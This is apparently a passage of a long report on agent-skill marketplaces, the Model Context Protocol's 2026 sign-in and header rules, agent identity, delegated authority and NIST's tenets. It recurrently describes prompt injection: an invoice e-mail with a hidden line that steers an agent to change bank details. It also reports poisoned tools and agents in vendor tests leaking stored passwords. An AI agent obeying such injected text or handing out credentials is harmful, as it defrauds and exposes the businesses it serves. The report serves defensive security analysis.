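Koi's figure is the closest to a count of confirmed malicious skills, but it describes ClawHub at the height of an attack. Since the clean-up, the true share of malicious skills has probably been a few per cent or less, though no study has confirmed this by having people read a random sample of the whole catalogue.

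### Harmless skills with wide powers

A marketplace could check what a skill is able to do as well as whether it is malicious. Seven in ten of the skills that Pandey and colleagues studied could do at least one thing with serious consequences, such as run commands, send data over the network or read credentials. Of those with the widest reach, four in five were judged benign. Such a skill may contain nothing malicious and still increase the harm an agent could do by following an instruction hidden in a supplier's e-mail.

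Users can rarely see these powers before they install a skill. Only 12.7% of the skills with readable settings used the format's optional field for pre-approved tools, and 59% of those (88% on ClawHub) listed less than the skill could do. The field has no term for reading passwords or other credentials, and it doesn't limit a skill to the tools it lists. In at least one major agent product, declaring tools in this field switches off confirmation prompts, so an honest declaration can make a skill less safe.

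Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces infer a skill's powers from its files and prioritize dangerous combinations. In their sample, 397 skills could both read credentials and send data out, few enough to check by hand. For the finance team, a notice that an invoice skill can read the mailbox and contact outside servers would be more useful than a Pass label, which does not show whether the skill needs either power.

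### Does curation help?

Marketplaces differ considerably in what they let in. Holzbauer and colleagues found in March that Skills.sh had no publisher login and added a skill to its index when someone installed it with the site's command-line tool. SkillsDirectory moderated submissions and required a GitHub login, as did ClawHub. The marketplaces' own scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

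Those figures can't be used to rank the marketplaces, because each marketplace used different scanners. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on two marketplaces, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. Their own AI analyser found a wider gap, with 38.8% flagged on ClawHub and 27.3% on Skills.sh. Pandey and colleagues found threats in 3.6% of ClawHub skills and 6.6% of those on skillsmp, but they sampled the two sites differently and saw no effect from either site's entry rules. These studies don't show that curation fails, because they can't separate the effect of a marketplace's rules from differences in what people publish there.

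Where a marketplace keeps the files makes a clearer difference. ClawHub stores its own copies, while Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory sent users to GitHub. If an author abandons or renames a GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and supply new files to everyone who follows the old link. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills open to this attack, one of which had 2,032 downloads. They registered the names themselves to keep attackers out. A marketplace that stores a fixed copy of each version prevents this attack without having to judge whether anyone is malicious.

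Large companies' stores have had problems too. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found weak vetting, developers using arbitrary names and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change a skill's software on their own servers after Amazon had approved it. An evaluation of ChatGPT's former plugin store raised privacy and safety concerns because outside developers wrote the plugins and the model relied on their descriptions. Both stores predate today's agent skills, so they are weak evidence about current directories, but changes after approval remain a problem for any store that lists remote tool servers.

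### Minimum duties and small publishers

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) starts with a case much like the finance team's. An invoice extension forwards a confidential attachment, and neither the company nor the marketplace can establish what ran, what it could access or whether switching it off worked. Bouzoukas would require marketplaces to verify publishers, disclose what each extension can access, provide an activity record and have a working shut-off. They would also have to limit risky actions by default and meet deadlines for removing abusive extensions and notifying users. Marketplaces would publish how many of their listings meet the publisher and disclosure rules, and how quickly they disable harmful ones.

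One objection is that such rules suit companies with compliance staff and would drive out publishers like the freelance bookkeeper. A related worry is that standards could protect big marketplaces from smaller ones. Bouzoukas responds to the second concern by arguing that the duties are basic and that independent reviewers can check them. That argument doesn't cover the burden on publishers, which depends on the duty.

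Verifying a publisher can take little effort. ClawHub displays an owner for 99.8% of its listings, but the owner may be just an account name, which ClawHavoc's attackers also had. Stronger checks would make it harder for a banned attacker to return. For packages such as plugins, ClawHub offers a check that ties releases to a specific GitHub project and automated workflow. That suits programmers, but not a bookkeeper who wants to publish a page of instructions. Proof of identity would be simpler for the bookkeeper, but the marketplace would hold more personal data, and Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's programming interface was exposing publishers' e-mail addresses.

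A known publisher can also make mistakes. ClawHub rated a skill for controlling Roku televisions as suspicious because it included poorly disclosed ways to send commands from outside, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had written it. Verification helps a marketplace find the person responsible for a skill, but skills from verified publishers still need the other checks.

Requiring every author to write an accurate list of a skill's powers would make disclosure more burdensome, and the existing lists suggest that many authors would get it wrong. The marketplace could produce the list instead. For comparison, the project check that Holzbauer and colleagues ran cost about one US cent per skill, or some $630 for a catalogue the size of ClawHub in June. The rules could also be lighter for skills that can do little. Nearly half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined scored zero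 for exposure, mostly because they contained only guidance or reference text. The invoice skill shouldn't qualify for lighter rules, however, because its plain text leads an agent to post bills.

An activity record and a working shut-off would place almost no burden on the bookkeeper, but a marketplace cannot provide them alone. The skill runs in the host, often on the user's machine. The marketplace can block new downloads, but it needs the host's cooperation to stop an installed copy. Reporting every action to the marketplace would also give it a detailed record of the company's invoices. These two duties make more sense for the host's developer, or for a company that runs both the host and the marketplace.

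False alarms already burden small publishers. If the AI scanner's test results held across ClawHub, it would flag about 19% of the skills that give no cause for review. When ClawHub blocks a release, its author can download the scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version. OpenClaw also publishes *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source tool for running several scanners before release, but using it takes some technical skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* rules allow automatic warnings, and later automatic sanctions, for publishers whose activity looks abusive. Weaker signals do not count, and banned users can appeal. A clear explanation and a prompt human answer to an appeal would probably help an honest freelancer more than an exemption from the duties.

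## What do tool protocols enforce, and who decides on them?

Most marketplace checks end when someone installs a component. After that, the finance agent's host and the integration firm's tool server communicate using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published document that nobody polices. It marks some rules as "must" and others as "should", but even a "must" rule protects the company only if the receiving program checks messages and refuses those that break the rule.

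### One call under the July 2026 rules

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. In the previous revision, a host and a server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that every later request had to include. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both. Each request now includes its protocol version and the host's capabilities, so any machine running the server can answer it, and a gateway can assess it without having seen earlier requests.

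To enter the paper supplier's bill, the host may first ask the server which versions and features it supports. The host then requests the list of tools and their descriptions. The July revision adds an expiry time for the list and a note on whether shared caches may store it. Caching reduces traffic, but Körbächer (2026) warns in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that a tampered description in a shared cache reaches every host until it expires.

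When the model selects the tool create_bill, the host sends the server a call with the tool's name and inputs. The server returns a result, an error or a request for more information. For example, it might request that the clerk confirm the 1,240 euros before it posts the bill. In a post about the new revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) says that servers may now make such requests only while they are processing a call, so each one traces back to something the user or the agent started. The host then repeats the original call with the answer included, and the server cannot determine whether a person or the host's software gave that answer.

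The Model Context Protocol places firmer safety duties on servers than on hosts. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit how often anyone calls a tool. It only recommends that hosts ask the user before sensitive operations, show the user the inputs, check results before the model reads them and log tool use.

Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the model a reference, such as the number of a draft bill, to pass back later. This makes visible the information that the session used to hide, but it also puts the reference in the text the model reads. Körbächer notes that an attacker could use a prompt injection to read the reference and reuse it. The server should therefore check the caller's permission on every call, rather than accept the reference as proof of permission.

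### Blocking a call by its name

Suppose the integration firm's server offers create_bill and update_bank_details, and the finance team wants the agent to use only the first. An e-mailed invoice contains a hidden line asking for new bank details, the model follows it, and the host sends a call that includes these two lines:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_bank_details
```

Both are headers, short labels sent ahead of the message. The July revision made them compulsory for calls to remote servers. Before July, a gateway had to parse the whole message to find the tool's name. The company's gateway has a rule that allows only calls to create_bill, so it returns an error and the server never receives the request. In most cases Körbächer had seen, companies never wrote such rules.

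A faulty or hijacked host could put create_bill in the header and update_bank_details in the message. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to compare the two and reject the call if they differ. Servers don't make this comparison for requests under older revisions, so a gateway that relies on the headers should refuse those requests. Names can also arrive encoded, and servers decode them before comparing. A gateway that blocks update_bank_details by matching plain text could miss the encoded name, but one that allows only create_bill would stop it.

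Gateway rules can also cover inputs if the server's developer marks them for copying into headers. The finance team could then enforce its 5,000-euro limit at the gateway. Only text, whole numbers and yes-or-no values can be copied, so an amount with decimals would have to be sent as text or in cents. Values inside a list can't be copied, so the gateway would still have to read the message to check the separate lines of an invoice.

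### Why a tool's name proves little

The gateway in this example has no information about what create_bill does. The integration firm chose the tool's name and wrote its description, and the code behind it could also change bank details. Comparing the header with the message doesn't help, because the server itself makes the comparison. The malicious e-mail tool postmark-mcp would have passed such a check, since it sent every e-mail as the agent asked and only added a hidden recipient. Headers also exist only on HTTP connections. A server on the user's own machine usually exchanges messages directly with the host, so a network gateway can't inspect them.

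Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. In a March post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a host might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. Hosts must treat a server's labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The labels can therefore prevent accidents when the server is honest, but not deliberate mislabeling.

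Some proposals would label tools that read private data, take in outside text or send data out, so that a host could stop an agent from combining all three. The finance agent may do all three every Monday. In spring 2026, the trust and sensitivity labels were still a draft in a list of proposals from Model Context Protocol.

### Tighter sign-in rules

Before an agent can use a protected server, someone has to grant it access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this stage optional. A remote server that supports authorization should follow OAuth, the standard behind the "allow" button that the finance manager clicked.

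The host first sends a request without a token. The tool server rejects it and directs the host to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. The host opens the authorisation server's page in the manager's browser. Once the manager approves, the browser returns a short-lived code to the host, which exchanges it for an access token. The host must specify which tool server the token is for, and each tool server must reject tokens issued for any other. If servers follow this rule, a thief who steals a token from one tool server can't use it at another.

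The July revision adds a check against mix-ups, in which an attacker who runs one of the authorisation servers a host uses tricks the host into sending it a code that another server issued. An authorisation server can include its own address with the code, and the host must now compare this with the address it recorded at the start. Servers "should" include the address but are not required to, and the host may proceed without it if the server has not announced that it includes one. The maintainers expect to make the address compulsory in a later revision.

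The revision also deprecates automatic registration, which many authorisation servers use to identify the programs asking for access. It lets any program register itself and supply the return address for codes. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends a replacement for hosts and servers with no prior relationship. The host's developer publishes a file at a fixed web address, with the program's name and permitted return addresses, and the authorisation server fetches it. An attacker can publish such a file, but only at an address the attacker controls, which the authorisation server can display or block. Automatic registration remains available as a fallback, and the maintainers cannot remove it before July 2027 under the project's deprecation policy.

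Another rule tends to widen access. When a token lacks a permission, the host should request a new token that covers the earlier permissions and the missing one. An agent that began by reading invoices could, after the user clicks "allow" a few times, hold a token with every permission it has ever needed.

### What researchers found on real servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Fudan University, measured how servers handled sign-in shortly before the July revision. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, they used two search engines that index internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each an MCP handshake. They confirmed 7,973 live servers:

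| Sign-in method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers, such as one that offers weather forecasts, may not need sign-in. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could fetch more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines can miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks, so the shares cover only servers that an outsider can reach.

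The team then tested 119 OAuth set-ups and confirmed at least one flaw in each. To make testing practical, they started with only the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, then dropped duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 with strict company access controls. The tested set-ups are therefore not typical of all MCP servers and were probably easier to attack than average.

The most common flaw, found on 114 of the 119 servers, was that anyone could register a program with any return address. An attacker could register a program with their own address and send the finance manager a link to the genuine login page. If the manager approved, the code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. On 81 servers, the team could omit or weaken PKCE, a one-time secret that ties a code to the program that requested it, so an intercepted code is useless to anyone else.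 The researchers did not take over any real accounts, but their reports led to nine entries in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

The July revision deals with only some of this:

| Weakness | How common | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign-in | 3,233 of 7,973 servers | None; sign-in remains optional |
| Registration accepts any return address | 114 of 119 | Automatic registration deprecated but still allowed |
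| PKCE missing or weakened | 81 of 119 | None; hosts have had to use PKCE since March 2025 |
| Approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 of 119 | None |

The PKCE result suggests that a stricter MCP specification won't be enough. Hosts already had to use PKCE, yet most of the tested servers accepted requests without it or with a weak form. Zhou and colleagues want MCP to require servers to enforce PKCE and restrict return addresses, but operators would still have to update their software and change their settings.

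Google, whose engineers maintain the official MCP library for the programming language Go, released a compatible version the same day the new revision came out. It is less clear how many servers have adopted the new rules. An August measurement in *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Some of those used fixed tokens, but often with predictable or even empty values. The sample differs from the Fudan one, so the two can't establish a trend. In a wider pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to let anyone run commands on the server's machine without signing in.

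### What MCP leaves to others

MCP sets no limits on what a tool may do. A call to create a bill for 50,000 euros is as valid as one for 50 euros, unless the server's developer has set a maximum. If the developer hasn't, the accounting service, the gateway or the token's scope has to limit the amount. For a server on the user's machine, the host or the operating system would have to restrict which files and connections the server can use.

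MCP doesn't prove that a server is honest either. The server supplies its own name, which doesn't have to be unique. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found that 5.5% of 1,899 servers had poisoned tools, which mislead the agents that use them.

The official MCP Registry, which the project opened as a preview in September 2025, records where to find a server and verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. For a downloadable package, it also checks that the package refers back to that name. It leaves malware scanning to package catalogues such as npm and to marketplaces that build on its list. These checks would have stopped someone who didn't control Postmark's domain from listing a copy of Postmark's server under it, but they would have allowed the same copy under the copier's own GitHub name.

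MCP has no common audit record. The July revision documents standard labels for linking a tool call in the host to the resulting work by the server and the services behind it. If all these systems used the labels and shared their records, the finance team could follow a bill from the clerk's request to the ledger. But MCP does not define what a log must contain, how long anyone must keep it or who may see it, and the integration firm could follow the protocol without keeping a log. The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, as one replacement.

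These gaps are wider when an agent passes work to another company's agent. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025 and that June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. An agent publishes a card listing its skills, address and the sign-in methods it accepts. Other agents can then send it tasks and follow their progress. For example, the finance agent might ask the paper supplier's agent to correct an invoice.

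Like a tool's description, the card contains whatever its publisher chose to write, and a signature on it can show only who issued it. A2A deliberately keeps the other agent's memory and tools private. A task may also be a plain-language request, which a gateway can't judge by checking for a tool name such as create_bill. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the sign-in flaws they found in MCP also occur in A2A.

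### Who decides what goes into MCP

Changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) start as written proposals. Working groups sort and develop the proposals in their own areas, but MCP's rules give the groups' leaders no authority to approve changes to the specification. Eight core maintainers have that authority, and they meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of the eight, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to this governance system, and those changes need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from a Linux Foundation company.

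In August 2026 the two leads published a plan for future revisions, *The New MCP Roadmap*. One of its five priorities is to use the same HTTP format for local and remote servers, which could give local calls the same headers as remote ones. Another includes a standard way for servers to recognise agents that act when no one is present to approve access. A working group is also developing server cards, which would let a host learn about a server before connecting to it. None of the five headings mentions audit records or checks on how servers behave.

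Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Model Context Protocol says this should prevent capture by any single organisation. Companies can still shape the protocol by paying engineers to work on it. Google, for example, says it led the move to self-contained requests because sessions worked badly on its cloud systems. It also co-founded the working group that handled the change and helped design the new headers.

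The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2025) launched on 9 December 2025 to house MCP and two other projects, is responsible for funding and strategy. Its eight top-tier members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Dues for this tier are $350,000, or $370,000 for companies new to the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's price list, and all eight places are taken. Each top-tier member gets a seat on the governing board, with influence over the budget and the choice of new projects. Each also has a representative on its technical committee, which reviews those projects.

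Companies with fewer than 100 employees pay $5,000 to $10,000 to join the Agentic AI Foundation. Associate members have no vote. In *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*, Salivio (2026) reported in February that the foundation had 146 members and that its new chair, Nalley, was an AWS executive.

Under MCP's rules, the foundation's board has no vote on the protocol's text. A company that wants to change a clause therefore probably gains more from having engineers in the working groups than from a board seat, though the largest members can afford both.

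### Should the industry write its own rules?

The engineers who run these systems know where the systems fail and can change the rules quickly. When MCP launched in November 2024, it had no compulsory sign-in rules for remote servers. It adopted OAuth the following March and has tightened the rules three times since. Under a newer policy, a change to the standard can't become final until the project has a test that helps developers check their software against it.

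A shared standard also lets a company use the same kind of gateway rule for every server. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, argues in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* that fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale. Gilbert's job is to promote the foundation, but the argument applies to the finance team, which would otherwise need separate controls for each supplier's system.

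The main argument against industry control is that companies have reason to keep rules weak when stricter ones would hurt their business. Compulsory sign-in, or an immediate end to automatic registration, would break existing servers and could slow MCP's spread. Many of the companies that fund and build MCP benefit from that spread, while much of the harm from a breach falls on deployers and the people whose data they hold. Deployers can join the foundation or take part in working groups, but a small firm is unlikely to spare an engineer for it.

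The July revision partly supports both views. Self-contained requests made servers cheaper to run at scale, and partner companies praise them for this in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. The same revision gave security teams the headers they need for gateway rules. Work seems to move quickly when it serves both commerce and oversight. The proposed trust labels mainly serve oversight and have taken longer. But they are also harder to design, because a dishonest server can mislabel its tools, so their slow progress is weak evidence of self-interest.

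A public standards body could give deployers more say, but it might respond more slowly to new attacks, and servers could still ignore its rules. MCP's official tests rate software libraries, and no one needs to pass them to run a server. The makers of popular hosts could put more pressure on operators by refusing to connect to servers that fail basic sign-in tests. Large customers could require servers to pass the same tests in their contracts.

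## How can a service tell which agent is acting and on whose authority?

Even if every server in the invoice example follows MCP's sign-in rules, the accounting service receives little more than a token and a request to create a bill for 1,240 euros. The token shows that the finance manager once clicked "allow", but it may not show whether the request came from the agent, another agent it started, or a thief with a copy of the token.

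The service needs to know which agent is calling, who it acts for, what it may do, and whether this bill fits what the clerk asked for. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others, since a service can know exactly which agent is calling and still not know whether anyone wanted the bill.

### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it someone's password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that this has become common with personal and work accounts.

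When an agent logs in with the manager's password, the accounting service can't distinguish it from the manager. The service records the manager as the author of the bill, although the clerk asked for it, and lets the agent do anything the manager can, perhaps including changing bank details. An opinion piece in FedScoop, *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, points out that no one can tell from a log of an employee's account whether the employee or an agent took an action. The login also contains nothing about Monday's request. The service has the same problem when an agent runs on the manager's laptop under the manager's user account, even if nobody gave the agent a password.

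A separate software account at least lets a service distinguish the agent from the manager. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that developers tend to give such accounts long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. These habits are riskier with an agent, which chooses its actions based on inputs its developer never saw and can pass work to other agents.

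The agent may also give the credential away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes Okta's tests of agents built with OpenClaw. One agent, asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, entered all its stored passwords and keys in a visible field. Another handed over a refresh token and then warned that someone should revoke it. Okta sells identity controls, and a few striking cases don't show how often agents fail this way. Still, it is safer to keep the credential in a gateway that attaches it to approved calls, because the agent then has no credential to leak.

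### Which agent is this?

Agents are hard to identify. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, notes that people can make many copies of an agent, that it may exist for only seconds, and that there is no standard process for issuing its credentials. An agent's identity can also remain active after its owner shuts the agent down.

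The accounting service couldn't identify the agent by the name of its model, because thousands of companies may use the same model. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving each agent an identity separate from its user, its model and any agent that started it. It is less clear how long that identity should last. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations.

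Many companies already identify running software with SPIFFE, a framework that could also work for agents. A service checks the program and issues it a signed identity document that expires within minutes. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, which is why the Drift intruder could use stolen ones. NIST recommends methods that tie a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

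These methods show that a known program is calling, but the program may have changed. Fiske uses the term "identity drift" for when an agent's abilities change but its level of trust doesn't. If the bookkeeper rewrites the invoice skill, the agent will keep the same name but follow different instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, that would let tokens carry evidence about the agent's software as well as its name.

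### A chain of narrower grants

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains that standard, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. It argues that agents should act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. An agent would prove what a user had allowed it to do, and the service could still identify it as a separate party. The paper also warns that if each vendor develops its own identity system, developers will have to build the same connections repeatedly and each system will have different weaknesses.

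South and co-authors' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* similarly extends existing identity and delegation methods to agents. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), such proposals use identity protocols to link the user, the agent and the agent's permissions. The accounting service can then identify all three together.

Suppose the finance team replaces the manager's weeks-old grant with a new one for each Monday. The invoice agent reads the e-mails and starts a sub-agent to enter the paper supplier's bill. The chain has two links:

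| Link | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to invoice agent | Read supplier invoices; create bills of up to 5,000 euros each in one ledger | Monday, 18:00 |
| Invoice agent to sub-agent | Create one bill for the paper supplier, up to 1,500 euros | Monday, 10:15 |

1. The manager signs in to the company's authorisation server and approves the first link. The server issues a signed token that names the manager, the agent, the task and the limits.
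2. At 10:05 the invoice agent gives the sub-agent a narrower token, which refers back to the first.
3. The sub-agent sends the bill to the accounting service with both links and proves that it holds the key for the second.
4. The accounting service checks the signatures, the expiry times and whether anyone has revoked either link. It confirms that the second link allows nothing beyond the first, and that a bill for 1,240 euros is within the second.
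5. It posts the bill and records the manager and both agents.

The manager can grant the invoice agent only permissions the manager has, and the invoice agent can pass on to the sub-agent only permissions it was granted. The service accepts a call from the sub-agent only if those passed-on permissions cover it. In this case, the manager did not grant the invoice agent permission to change the supplier's bank details. If a hidden line in an e-mail persuades the sub-agent to try to change them, the call fails, and the invoice agent can't give the sub-agent that permission either.

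The invoice agent's model may still choose badly when it decides what to pass on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* separates that choice, which can depend on a model, from the cryptography that stops any later link from exceeding an earlier link's permissions. CapScope, described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), adds a limit on permissions for the whole task. It derives the limit from trusted input, stores each agent's permissions where the model can't alter them, and checks every tool call. This approach is close to the remedy Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem in 1988.

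The accounting service may not be able to read such detailed limits. Traditional access tokens often have broad scopes, such as "create bills", that don't specify a supplier or amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that can express finer limits, and to work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of a grant along a chain of agents and services.

The chain can also end at the integration firm if the firm's tool server uses its own token to reach the accounting service. The firm must then either check the limits itself or pass the chain on. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) adds that a service may need information about an earlier agent. For example, the sub-agent could be working correctly while the invoice agent that instructs it has been hijacked.

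### Revoking the first grant

Suppose the manager notices something wrong at 10:10 and revokes the first grant. The invoice agent should lose its access at once, and so should the sub-agent, because its authority came from that grant. The accounting service should refuse the next call from either agent.

If the manager revokes the grant, a service that checks only expiry times would still accept the sub-agent's token for another five minutes and the invoice agent's until six in the evening. The accounting service can instead check with the authorisation server before each call that the grant still stands, but this is slower and fails if that server is down. Alternatively, the authorisation server can issue tokens that last a few minutes and renew them only while the manager's grant stands. Revocation then takes effect within minutes, without a query for every bill.

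Revocation is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose a sub-agent looks up supplier records for both the finance team and the purchasing department. VERA, a scheme described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, cuts individual links and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path to it remains valid. If finance's link were cut, the sub-agent could continue to work for purchasing. But it should not use purchasing's authority to finish the job for finance, or it would become a confused deputy.

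Revocation has to take effect in every system that holds the credential. In the OpenCode breach, a key deleted from Console remained valid at the AI provider. Revocation also does not undo what the agent has already done. A bill that the agent posted at 10:08 stays in the ledger until someone reverses it, and any e-mails it copied elsewhere remain there.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST has been working on these problems through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The February 2026 concept paper proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and NIST took comments until 2 April. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that NIST received about 650 replies, most with dozens of pages of attachments. The August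 post on borrowed logins drew on those replies. FedScoop reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and run software.

On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written with Galluzzo, Bill Fisher and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. By then the project's title said "SI" instead of "AI", because a September executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The account in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* suggests five groups of requirements, which would affect the finance team as follows:

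| What the tenets ask for | Problem it addresses | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, traceable to whoever launched it | Shared logins hide who acted | The ledger names the agent as well as the manager |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Permissions accumulate, and stolen credentials stay useful | The sub-agent's token covers one bill and lasts ten minutes |
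| A person's involvement when the stakes rise | An agent can do serious damage before anyone notices | A bill above 5,000 euros waits for the manager |
| Separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try | Prompt injection can persuade an agent to widen its own access | The service refuses a change of bank details, whatever the model decides |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | An agent or intruder could hide its actions | The agent can't delete the entry for a false bill |

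The tenets are meant to work together. To stop a confused deputy, NIST combines clear delegation, minimal access, rules kept apart from the agent, and access decisions made by fixed code. Companies are supposed to adjust the controls to the risk, so an agent that only reads weather forecasts would need fewer.

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions can fail if it happens too often. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which thieves flood someone with login prompts until the person approves one. A manager who gets forty requests from an agent in one morning may approve them in the same way. One possible remedy NIST mentions is a "flight plan", a set of actions the user agrees to in advance.

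NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and its August post indicates some of the gaps. SPIFFE and OAuth already provide much of what an agent needs within one company, but a shop or bank that deals with a customer's personal agent has little control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that tie agents to users, but NIST describes this work as early-stage. The concept paper left outside agents from untrusted sources for later, and NIST has since added consumer uses to the project.

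Experts disagree on whether to adapt existing standards or replace them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls systems built on OAuth and OpenID Connect "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of short-lived agents and proposes a decentralised alternative. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes extending the systems companies already have. Galluzzo says this second approach has more support among those who replied to NIST. The finance team's two-link chain also supports it, since most of the parts exist, but that example is weaker evidence for chains that cross many companies. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* notes that earlier work often covers only one part of the problem or proposes a standard without testing it across different agent frameworks.

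The tenets are guidance in a blog post, and no company has to follow them. NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then a practice guide with working examples. The NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page.

### A valid chain can carry a false bill

Critics of identity schemes argue that knowing who is acting doesn't show that the action is right. If a hidden instruction leads the invoice agent to create a false bill for 4,900 euros, every signature will be genuine and the amount will be below the limit. Several readers made this point in comments on NIST's August post, including one who argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

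*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) cites work concluding that no fixed check can verify intent and that a system can only estimate how likely an action is to match it. Like David C, the paper would therefore use ordinary code outside the model for the final check. For the finance team, a model could flag an unusual bill for a person to review, but the model's approval shouldn't be enough to post a bill.

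Supporters of delegation can reply that narrower grants let a service check part of the user's intent. If the clerk approves a list of five suppliers and amounts, the accounting service can reject a sixth bill. The clerk then has to read the invoices, which is part of the work the agent was meant to save. Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, applies a similar idea to shopping by tying an agent's purchase to a person's signed authorisation. But a signature doesn't rule out the possibility that a forged invoice fooled the clerk.

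A chain also leaves legal questions open. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The finance manager may have been able to click "allow" without the company's permission to let software post bills.

### Surveillance and gatekeepers

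An identifier that makes agents accountable can also make people easier to track. If someone's personal agent shows the same identifier to a bank, a pharmacy and a travel site, those companies could combine their records about that person. The risk is smaller for the finance agent, since the accounting service already knows its customer, but the identifier could still reveal which employee was working and when.

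One option is to disclose only what the service needs. SpruceID, a company that makes digital credentials, recommended that NIST consider SD-JWT, a format built for this. The issuer calculates a kind of fingerprint for each attribute in a credential and signs the set of fingerprints. The agent reveals only the attributes it chooses, and the service checks them against the signed fingerprints. The accounting service could learn that the agent may post bills for this company up to 5,000 euros, without learning the manager's name or job title. The company would keep the full record in case of a dispute.

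Revealing different attributes to each service doesn't fully protect privacy, because two services that receive the same signed credential can still recognise it. To prevent this, the agent needs a fresh credential for each service. The issuer can also see which services the agent uses and when, if every service checks with it whether a grant is still valid. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem because services don't need to check.

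Issuers could also become gatekeepers. If major services accepted agents from only a few identity providers, those providers could charge high fees, favour their own products or cut someone off from all of those services. A person who runs an open-source agent at home might find no provider willing to vouch for it. Blycha and colleagues would go further and have organisations admit only registered agents. That would make it easier to find the person responsible for an agent, but would give whoever runs the registry great power.

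Open standards help because they let a service accept credentials from many issuers without building a new connection for each. People can create decentralised identifiers without a central provider. But an attacker can create thousands of them, and a service still has to decide whom to trust to vouch for the person behind each one. For the accounting service, the issuer could be the finance team's company, since it is already the customer and is responsible for the bills. A shop has no such relationship with a stranger whose agent contacts it, so it is more likely to rely on a large provider.

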